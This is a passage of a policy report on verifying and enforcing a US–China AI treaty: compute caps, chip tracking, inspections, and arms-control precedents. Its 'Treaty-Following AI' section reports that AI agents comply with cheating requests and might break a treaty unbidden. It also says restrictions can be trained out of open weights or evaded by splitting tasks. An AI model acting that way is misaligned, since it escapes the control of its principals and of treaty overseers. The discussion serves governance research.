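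A halt also increases the reward for cheating, because a secret project would have no competition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could break out of a halt quickly if it still had its chips. Under their assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the estimated size of Huawei's Horinger site, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breaking out might take a decade or more, but people would also lose much of the AI they use now. A speed limit gives a cheat less of an advantage, because its rivals keep advancing too.

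Restrictions on research would be easier to impose in China than in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. AI researchers would probably sue over a similar rule for AI research, and there are many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

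### Who decides when to lift the limit?

Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The tests might include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could also insist on solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Judging whether such conditions have been met is largely subjective, so a government that benefited from the halt could always find one that was unmet.

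Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a decision to lift the halt. Either could also weaken the halt over time by blocking cuts to the compute cap as AI methods become more efficient. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A state whose researchers had found a more efficient method might prefer to leave the cap where it was. Majority voting would stop a single state from blocking a lower cap, but it would give other countries power over American and Chinese industry.

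Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse central chip sites, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that an unrestrained race is more dangerous, because if someone managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good answer to those who want no limits at all, but it is less convincing against supporters of a speed limit, which would also restrain the race and need much less surveillance.

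## How could each state check that the others are keeping their promises?

A state could secretly break a testing rule, a compute cap or a weapons ban, so if it wants its rivals to believe it is complying, it has to let them check. Inspection is therefore a separate obligation, and perhaps the hardest to accept. A cap on training means giving up some future products, but inspection lets a rival's officials, or their instruments, into the buildings where a country's companies keep their most valuable secrets.

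### What earlier treaties left out

The nuclear powers mostly limited what they could already observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. According to the New Indian Express, this was because other countries could detect an atmospheric test from a distance but not an underground one. Inspectors could have settled doubtful cases by visiting the site, but the United States wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

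SALT I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, limited the launchers for long-range missiles because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that arms control treaties kept such a clause through New START in 2010. An AI treaty could include one without requiring states to give up much.

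Governments accepted closer inspection only later. START I, signed in 1991, let each side keep inspectors at certain missile factories around the clock, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. New START dropped this but allowed 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on individual missiles. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but neither could any longer confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

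### How openness can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. In its model, one state could build weapons and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. A deal between them works only if the monitoring state has a good enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating. It also requires that what the monitoring state learns not give it so large a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and use that advantage. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two states keep arming even though both would gain from stopping.

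Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and many people concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The obstruction meant inspectors could never reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission. The Iraqi and interwar cases, together with the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

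Inspecting AI could be even more dangerous than counting missiles, because an inspector who managed to copy a model's weights would have the model itself. A list of data centres could also help rivals choose targets for sabotage. Similar concerns about proprietary information led the United States to reject inspections for biological weapons, according to Wasil and colleagues.

### How good does detection have to be?

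The race game gives a rough answer. When the catastrophe costs 100 points, a state gets 60 for keeping the deal and 85 for cheating while the other keeps it. Suppose that a state caught cheating gets only 40, because both then race. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

40*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 − 45*p*,

which is less than 60 once *p* exceeds 25/45, or about 56%.

Detection can deter a state even when it is far from certain. Several weak methods may be enough if they fail independently. If six methods each have a 13% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.87⁶, or about 57%. If each has a 30% chance, the combined chance is about 88%.

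If a state values winning so highly that undetected cheating would bring it 125 points instead of 85, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to more than 76%. The calculation also assumes that the other side always responds to violations it detects. NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to protect the negotiating process and avoid acting on its opponents' violations. With the payoff at 85 points, if a government responded to only two thirds of the violations it found, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83%. If it responded to only half, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

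The same game illustrates Coe and Vaynman's second condition. Without a deal, both states race and get 40 points each, which is 20 fewer than with the deal. A state will therefore refuse any inspection if it expects the harm from lost secrets or greater vulnerability to exceed 20 points.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which this calculation leaves out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. A government could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question.

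### Why chips are the thing to count

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, considered which ingredient of AI to track and chose chips. AI chips are specialised physical objects that only a few companies can make. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are hard to track.

The number of chips also limits how quickly anyone can train a model. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable estimate of what it achieves in practice. A thousand of them therefore perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The times for other sites follow from the same figures:

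| H100 chips at the site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years |

(The estimate of two weeks for a site the size of Horinger to reach 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed.)

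The lower the cap, the smaller the sites inspectors have to find. An unknown site with 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month, but would need eight years to break one of 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which specify caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Even a site with 10,000 chips would take about eight years to break the highest of these caps.

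Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Enforcing that cap, the strictest proposed, would therefore require finding violations smaller than those the most detailed verification plan was meant to catch.

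The task also gets harder over time if governments lower the cap to keep up with better training methods. If the cap fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites a hundred times smaller, assuming chips had not improved.

### Following chips from the factory to the data centre

Inspectors would start tracking AI chips at the factories, where they could estimate the maximum output from the number of machines that print circuits, then record an identifying number for each chip. Officials would follow the chips through packaging, shipping and installation, and compare the records with customs data and large payments. At the data centre, inspectors would check the chips' numbers against the list and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the International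 Atomic Energy Agency already puts numbered seals on nuclear material so that inspectors can tell if someone has moved it.

Physical inspections detect missing chips and undeclared deliveries. They need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think they could start immediately if governments allowed them. Future chips might report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip messages and time its replies, which limits how far away it can be. This would reveal only the chip's general area, but it would save inspectors many visits. Manufacturers would first have to make the chips more resistant to tampering.

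The main difficulty is accounting for the chips that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips does not always reveal where they are. Epoch's list of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total, though Epoch was looking only for the biggest and most visible sites. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, officials would have to search for the older ones only once, when the agreement began.

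Rivals would learn from a register of chips how much computing power a country has and where it is. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state that fears an attack on its data centres may still object, but analysts can already find many of the largest ones using public information.

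### What satellites and power meters can show

A state can look for large data centres without asking permission. Satellite photographs show their cooling equipment, and infrared images show the heat they give off. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is only one study, and that it used public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

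Electricity records can confirm that a building runs a large, steady load and show roughly how much computing it could be doing. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for officials to examine one by one. Smaller data centres are harder to pick out, because 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts and millions of other businesses use about that much power.

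Satellite images and electricity records can both be used now. Satellites mostly show things a government couldn't keep private anyway, while getting electricity records normally requires the power company to cooperate. Neither method shows what the chips are computing, so both are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan its visits.

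### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues divide the rest of the problem into parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer did the training it declared and that this training obeyed the rules. They also have to rule out other large projects on the same chips, and large groups of undeclared chips. A state that wants to cheat will probably choose whichever part the inspectors check least well, so strong checks on the others do not make up for a weak one.

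Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would hand over its code, its data and copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors would choose some stretches of the run, repeat them on another set of computers, and see whether they got the same weights. They could then add up the time all the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time available.

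Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days, it has 7.2 million chip-hours, each providing 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 694,000 of them, so the owner has to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours to show that no such run took place. A data centre with 100,000 chips has to account for more than 99%. A run could also use unexplained hours from several months, so the records would have to be even more complete.

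Such checks would expose the developer's code, data and weights, which are what a rival would most want. The repeated runs would therefore have to take place in a computing centre that both countries trusted to release only the result. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and nobody has yet built such a centre for the United States and China.

Devices could do some of the checking automatically. Three of Baker and colleagues' six "layers" of verification use them:

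- **Security features inside the chip** could make it run only approved system software and keep a record of its work. They would give the most complete picture, but manufacturers would have to make them much more secure, and owners might have to replace chips they already have.
- **Network taps** would record the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Technicians could fit some versions to existing chips.
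- **Sensors** would measure such things as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They reveal less about the model, but inspectors would still have to repeat parts of the work on trusted computers.

Some of the technology for checking exists in an early form. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced chips with confidential computing, which lets one party test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network device that would record a data centre's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. That would help because neither the United States nor China wants to rely on the other's chips. But the design is still only a schematic, and it would not help find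 undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also favour the simpler measure of limiting how much data can pass between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still run models that answer customers' questions, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, so checking the limit would reveal much less than repeating a training run would.

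Most of the other devices need years of work. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risks, expects that a deadly AI accident could lead Trump to demand that China stop development. But he says in Shapira's October 2026 interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no existing technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

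### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

The other three layers are staff interviews, whistleblower protection, and the work of intelligence agencies. They depend on people, and governments could start using them much sooner.

Inspectors can learn things from people and documents that no power meter would reveal, such as whether a company carried out a required test. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to make such an accusation even when the rules allow it. There is a milder precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

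Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step toward verifying commitments to slow down. The Indian Express quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Permanent foreign inspectors could do the same, but they would also learn a great deal about the company's methods. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access so that they could rule out a forbidden training run without learning exactly what else the company was working on.

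Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a secret project at a site inspectors do not know about. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed nuclear work that Iran had kept from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty could require confidential reporting channels and protection from punishment, and other countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The treaty could also offer financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

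A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and it reveals few other secrets if people may report only violations, and only to a designated office. But nobody knows how well it would work against a government that chose loyal staff and threatened anyone who talked. It also depends on enough people knowing about a secret project. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret laboratory will need fewer human scientists, so fewer people will be able to report it.

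Intelligence agencies will watch their rivals with or without a treaty. They can combine intercepted messages, financial records and human sources, and they may find what an official inspector would never be shown. But publishing this evidence may reveal its source, and if it stays secret, other members of the treaty would have to take an American or Chinese accusation on trust.

### Which promises are easiest to check?

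No method works equally well for every obligation. A rough ranking, from the easiest to check to the hardest, looks like this:

| Promise | Best available evidence | How well others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs below a high cap, such as 10²⁶ FLOP | Chip records, satellites, power data, inspections | Well, once officials have located most chips and have access to the largest sites |
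| Put safeguards on released models | Tests by outsiders | Well for public models, poorly for internal ones |
| Protect weights and report incidents | Security audits, victims' records, whistleblowers | Partly |
| Keep training runs below a low cap, such as 10²⁴ FLOP | The same as for a high cap, but covering much smaller sites | Partly, and less well as chips improve |
| Stop certain kinds of AI research | Whistleblowers, intelligence, reviews of code | Poorly |
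| Limit the rate of self-improvement | Embedded evaluators, records of what models are used for | Poorly |
| Do not use AI for secret weapons research | Defectors and intelligence | Very poorly |

Research ranks low because much of it takes little equipment. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from automated reviews of a company's code to undercover operations. One of the more promising is to examine training runs at large monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a secret team from using its discoveries on a large scale, even if nobody had noticed the original research. Scher is uncertain how well these measures would work, and warns that governments could misuse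 some of them for political repression.

The rate of self-improvement ranks low because it is hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure even the frontier. To check a compulsory waiting period instead, inspectors would need to see what employees were asking a new model to do, which is among a company's most sensitive information.

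Weapons research is the hardest to check because harmless and forbidden work can look the same. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to look more closely to find a violation, which exposes more unrelated secrets. AI-assisted biology meets both conditions, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors.

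This order differs sharply from Amodei's ladder, which begins with the promises that states would most readily make. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is on its lowest rung, but other governments could hardly check whether a state was keeping it. A cap on the largest training runs would require the leading states to give up much more, but they could check compliance with it better than with almost anything else on the list.

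Governments can start preparing to verify a cap before they agree on one. IFP, the Washington think tank that estimated China's access to chips, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together. The two countries could work together on a network tap or a trusted computing centre without committing to slow down. If they wait until an accident makes them want an agreement, they may then have to spend two years building the equipment to check it.

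## What would bring states in and keep them from breaking the rules?

Inspectors may catch a state breaking an AI treaty, but there is no world police force to make it stop, so the treaty itself has to give each state reasons to join, obey and stay. Most of the treaties researchers have measured did not do this well.

### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest evidence is a 2022 review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. It found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which 82 were good enough to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall,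 and some may have done harm.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was a means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the race game, where inspections deter cheating only if somebody acts on what they find.

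These findings apply only partly to an AI agreement. Poirier and Hoffman write that treaties in the weaker fields, including security, have either not worked or lack rigorous studies. The review also left out treaties between two countries, such as SALT I and New START, but the most likely AI agreement is between two countries. The effects of security treaties are hard to measure because nobody can observe how many states would have built nuclear weapons without one. The link between enforcement and effectiveness may also partly run the other way, if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep.

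### A treaty that members want to keep

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and members can usually leave. The economist Scott Barrett has spent much of his career studying self-enforcing treaties, in which each member does better by staying in and complying, given how the others would react if it didn't.

Suppose a country loses 10 points by restraining itself, but its restraint gives every country, including itself, 4 points. A country that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 6. Three countries that do so together each gain 2 (3 × 4 − 10). If one of them left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop. The one that left would then get nothing, so all three stay. Four members would each gain 6, but one that left would get 12, because the remaining three would still gain from restraint. The agreement therefore shrinks back to three members, even if twenty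 countries would benefit from it.

Barrett (1998) proved in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that, more generally, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in games of this kind. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can still be small. Cooperation on AI is easier to sustain while few states can build frontier models, as is the case for now. If only the United States and China can build them, neither can leave without ending the agreement, which gives both a reason to stay. Once ten states can build them, each may hope that the other nine will keep the agreement going if it leaves.

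According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), a treaty must also get states to join, get them to comply, and change what they do, all at the same time. Meeting only two of these conditions is easy. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. An AI declaration without duties would likewise attract members and be complied with, but it would not change what states do.

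The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required some countries to cut emissions, but it relied on them to carry out their own penalties. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one. Canada, which was about 30% over its target in 2005, left the protocol in 2012. An AI treaty that punished an oversized training run by cutting the offender's compute allowance for the next year would have the same flaw.

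World trade rules work better because the injured party punishes the violator. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

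### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made it costly to stay out. Under the trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer customers and suppliers. Barrett writes that the threat of these bans was enough and that members never had to carry it out.

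Joining also became easier for poorer countries. More than 140 developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years before they had to start cutting (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024, *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*). Rich countries paid for the transition through a fund. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.1 billion and the fund had paid out $3.9 billion (Multilateral Fund, *Pioneering environmental change*). India, which had planned to make more of the chemicals, held out at first. It joined in 1992, when its export market was shrinking and payments were on offer (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

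Some economists suspect that self-enforcing treaties only commit states to what they would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol made a difference.

But ozone was an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes existed and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to sell the new ones. An AI company that gives up training a more capable model has no harmless substitute to sell instead.

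### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) explains that the treaty offered three things to states that renounced nuclear weapons: peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV), a promise of good-faith talks to end the arms race (Article VI) and a right to leave (Article X). Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which suggests that the bargain has helped, though American security guarantees to allies are probably much of the reason.

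The other members are not satisfied that the nuclear powers have kept the disarmament half of the bargain. In May 2026 the members' five-yearly review ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned these powers not to assume that other states would keep their half of the bargain whatever the nuclear powers did, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

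India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty let five states keep their weapons and denied them to everyone else. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India anyway, which removed much of the penalty for staying out.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it argued that the time served in 1993 counted toward the required three months' notice. The inspectors' governing board referred the case to the Security Council a month later, according to Bhutan's Office of the Attorney General's *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

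Iran may be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, 130 Iranian lawmakers demanded withdrawal. They argued that inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. At the May conference, the American delegate had called Iran a prolific violator, saying it had denied inspectors access and enriched uranium beyond any civilian need. Iran's foreign ministry said on 23 November that the country was still a member, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Whoever is right about Iran, a government deciding whether to declare its data centres will have noticed that Iran's declared nuclear sites were attacked.

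### Rewards that a state can lose

In an AI treaty, access to chips, models and a share of the profits could take the place of nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. These rewards differ in how easily the giver can withdraw them. A provider can cut off online access to a model within minutes, but a state that breaks the rules can keep using its chips for years and any model weights it has received indefinitely. Givers will prefer rewards they can withdraw, but receivers will want permanent ones.

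Promises of future benefits are even less certain. A state that trails in AI may agree to stay behind in return for a share of the gains, but *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on making AI agents obey treaties, warns that the leader could break its promise to share them once it was too powerful for anyone to object. The trailing state should want its share early and in instalments, before it has given up too much.

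Rewards for poorer countries need not cost much. The $5.1 billion pledged to the Montreal fund since 1991 is about 1% of what the largest cloud companies will invest in 2026 alone, which industry estimates put at $527 billion. A fund of that size could buy hospitals and universities a good deal of access to existing models, though it could not build a frontier laboratory in every region.

### Penalties and exits

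The obvious penalty is to stop selling chips. Few companies make the best chips, so a ban would be easier to organise than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. But it would work slowly on a state that already has plenty of chips. It would also cost the sellers money, and they may ask the other members to compensate them.

Members could add economic sanctions and travel bans, or suspend an offender's vote and its access to shared models. Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less believable, because carrying them out also hurts the punisher. Severe penalties can also lead states to weaken the rules during negotiations so that the penalties never apply. A brief suspension would therefore probably deter late incident reports better than the threat of a trade war.

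A treaty also needs to let states withdraw, since few governments would sign away the right to defend themselves if a rival cheated. The United States gave six months' notice when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and again when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Even six months might be too short for an AI treaty. If the notice period were three months, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state with 100,000 H100s could wait it out and then finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, four months after announcing its withdrawal.

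North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests three rules for an AI agreement. The notice period should start over if a state suspends its withdrawal. Inspectors should stay until the last day. A state that leaves should have to return or shut down any chips it received as a member. Nobody could force it to do that, but if it refused, the other members would learn early what it was planning.

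### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a state's commitment to a treaty into its AI systems. It adapts an earlier idea by O'Keefe and others, "law-following AI", to agreements between states. A government's AI agents would carry out its instructions but refuse any that violated a particular treaty. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and in this case governments would negotiate the text.

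The paper argues that ordinary AI agents will make treaties harder to trust. A loyal agent with no regard for the law will do things that many officials would refuse. In experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Such an agent has no conscience and no career to protect, and it is less likely to talk to a journalist. It may even break a treaty without orders because it judges that its government would benefit, and the other side cannot tell whether anyone ordered the violation.

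AI agents that refused to help governments break a treaty would restore some of the protection that treaties now get from reluctant officials and whistleblowers. States could also rely on less intrusive inspections, because a government whose agents all obeyed the treaty would find it harder to cheat.

That depends on knowing that all the agents obey the restriction. A rival would have to check which models a government was running, and the government could run an unrestricted one in a hidden data centre. Anyone with the weights could also train the restriction away, as people already do with the safeguards on open-weight models. A government could divide a forbidden project into tasks that each looked harmless. Current agents also do not reliably follow rules, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

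The paper leaves open whether treaty-following agents are feasible, and it covers only agents that states deploy, leaving those of private companies for later. Most frontier research takes place in companies, so an agreement to slow that research would have to cover their agents too. For now, treaty-following agents look useful as an addition at data centres that inspectors already monitor, but not very useful elsewhere.

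### Who could punish the United States or China?

The Security Council could not enforce the rules against the United States or China, because both can veto its sanctions. The steel dispute shows that the United States sometimes gives way to well-aimed tariffs, but the steel tariffs it dropped protected only one industry. A president who believed that "whoever wins AI wins" would be very unlikely to give up the country's lead in AI to spare Florida's orange growers from tariffs.

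China could punish the United States for breaking a treaty by withholding rare earths, and the United States could punish China by withholding chips. But Washington already denies China the best American chips, so it has less left to withhold. If a treaty let China buy advanced chips in large numbers, China would have more to lose by breaking it. The sales would be a concession, but they would also give Washington leverage, though China would still benefit from the chips already delivered if the deal collapsed.

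The strongest sanction either state has is to start racing again. Suppose the states replay the race game every year and a catastrophe would take 100 points from each. A state that cheats gets 85 points a year instead of 60 until the other notices, then 40 a year once both are racing. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one year, the state gains 25 points compared with complying, then loses 20 every year after that. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if the agreement had more than 2.25 years left when the cheating began, or more than 4.5 years if the violation stays hidden for two.

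The threat to resume the race therefore works best in an agreement with no end date. Barrett similarly prefers the Montreal Protocol's permanent cuts to the Kyoto Protocol's five-year limits. The threat would fail if one year of secret development were enough to win outright, because the race would be over before the other side could resume it.

The threat to race if a rival cheats also has to be believable. A state that counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100 points does better by racing against a cheat than by holding back, so it will race. If it counts the loss as 1,000 points, it does better by holding back, so its threat is a bluff. This doesn't matter if the rival is just as frightened, because the rival won't cheat either. But a rival that counts the loss as 100 points could cheat and expect to get away with it. A state that fears AI more is therefore less likely to cheat, but also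 less able to deter others from cheating.

The threat of a smaller response might be more credible. Trade rules let a country harmed by a tariff respond with one of similar value, and an AI treaty could let a state respond to an illegal training run with one of the same size. Unlike a retaliatory tariff, however, a second dangerous training run would add to the risk for the whole world.

*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic. It argues that any leader who understood the danger of superintelligence, which the book says would kill everyone, would want to join a ban and help enforce it. Members could use military force against a state that went ahead regardless, and the article cites the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Force might stop a small country that faced both great powers,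 but it isn't a solution if one of those powers breaks the ban, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The article also admits that some government might go ahead if it believed it had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death.

### Two powers or everyone?

A deal between two powers is quicker to negotiate, and each knows that leaving would end the deal. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups work better, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But a deal between the United States and China alone would lose its value as other countries caught up, and either could hide a data centre in a country outside the deal.

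Many of the other 191 UN members dislike the idea for a different reason. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian newspaper commentary, warns that Washington and Beijing could decide between themselves what counts as an "incident" or a dangerous capability and present the result to everyone else. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not make the capability gap permanent. India, Japan and South Korea did not join the 22 leaders who called in September for control of frontier models.

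In India's view, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the gap between states that had nuclear weapons and states that didn't. A halt to AI development could have a similar effect. The same cap would apply to everyone, but American and Chinese companies would keep the best existing models, and nobody else could train models as good. Scher and colleagues would admit other states with significant power or leverage to the governing council, but this would not help most countries.

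The Montreal Protocol gave latecomers ten extra years to comply. A similar delay would work badly for frontier AI, because a country could use it to build what an AI treaty forbids. It would be safer to let latecomers catch up as far as the treaty's cap, help them get chips, and guarantee them access to the leaders' existing models on published terms. If the cap were well below today's best models, most of the benefit to latecomers would come from that access.

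The states that make chips and chipmaking machines can ask for more, because the two powers need their help to count and withhold chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could demand seats on the council in return. They would find it much harder to use this leverage against Washington, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection and the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts. They have the most leverage over third countries, which could not build a large frontier data centre without their products.

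Countries without chip factories can still use access to their markets as leverage. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could admit only AI agents that meet agreed standards. The Tribune argues that competition between American and Chinese companies for customers gives India some influence, which India should use before the definitions are fixed. India already belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO, China's organisation for AI cooperation.

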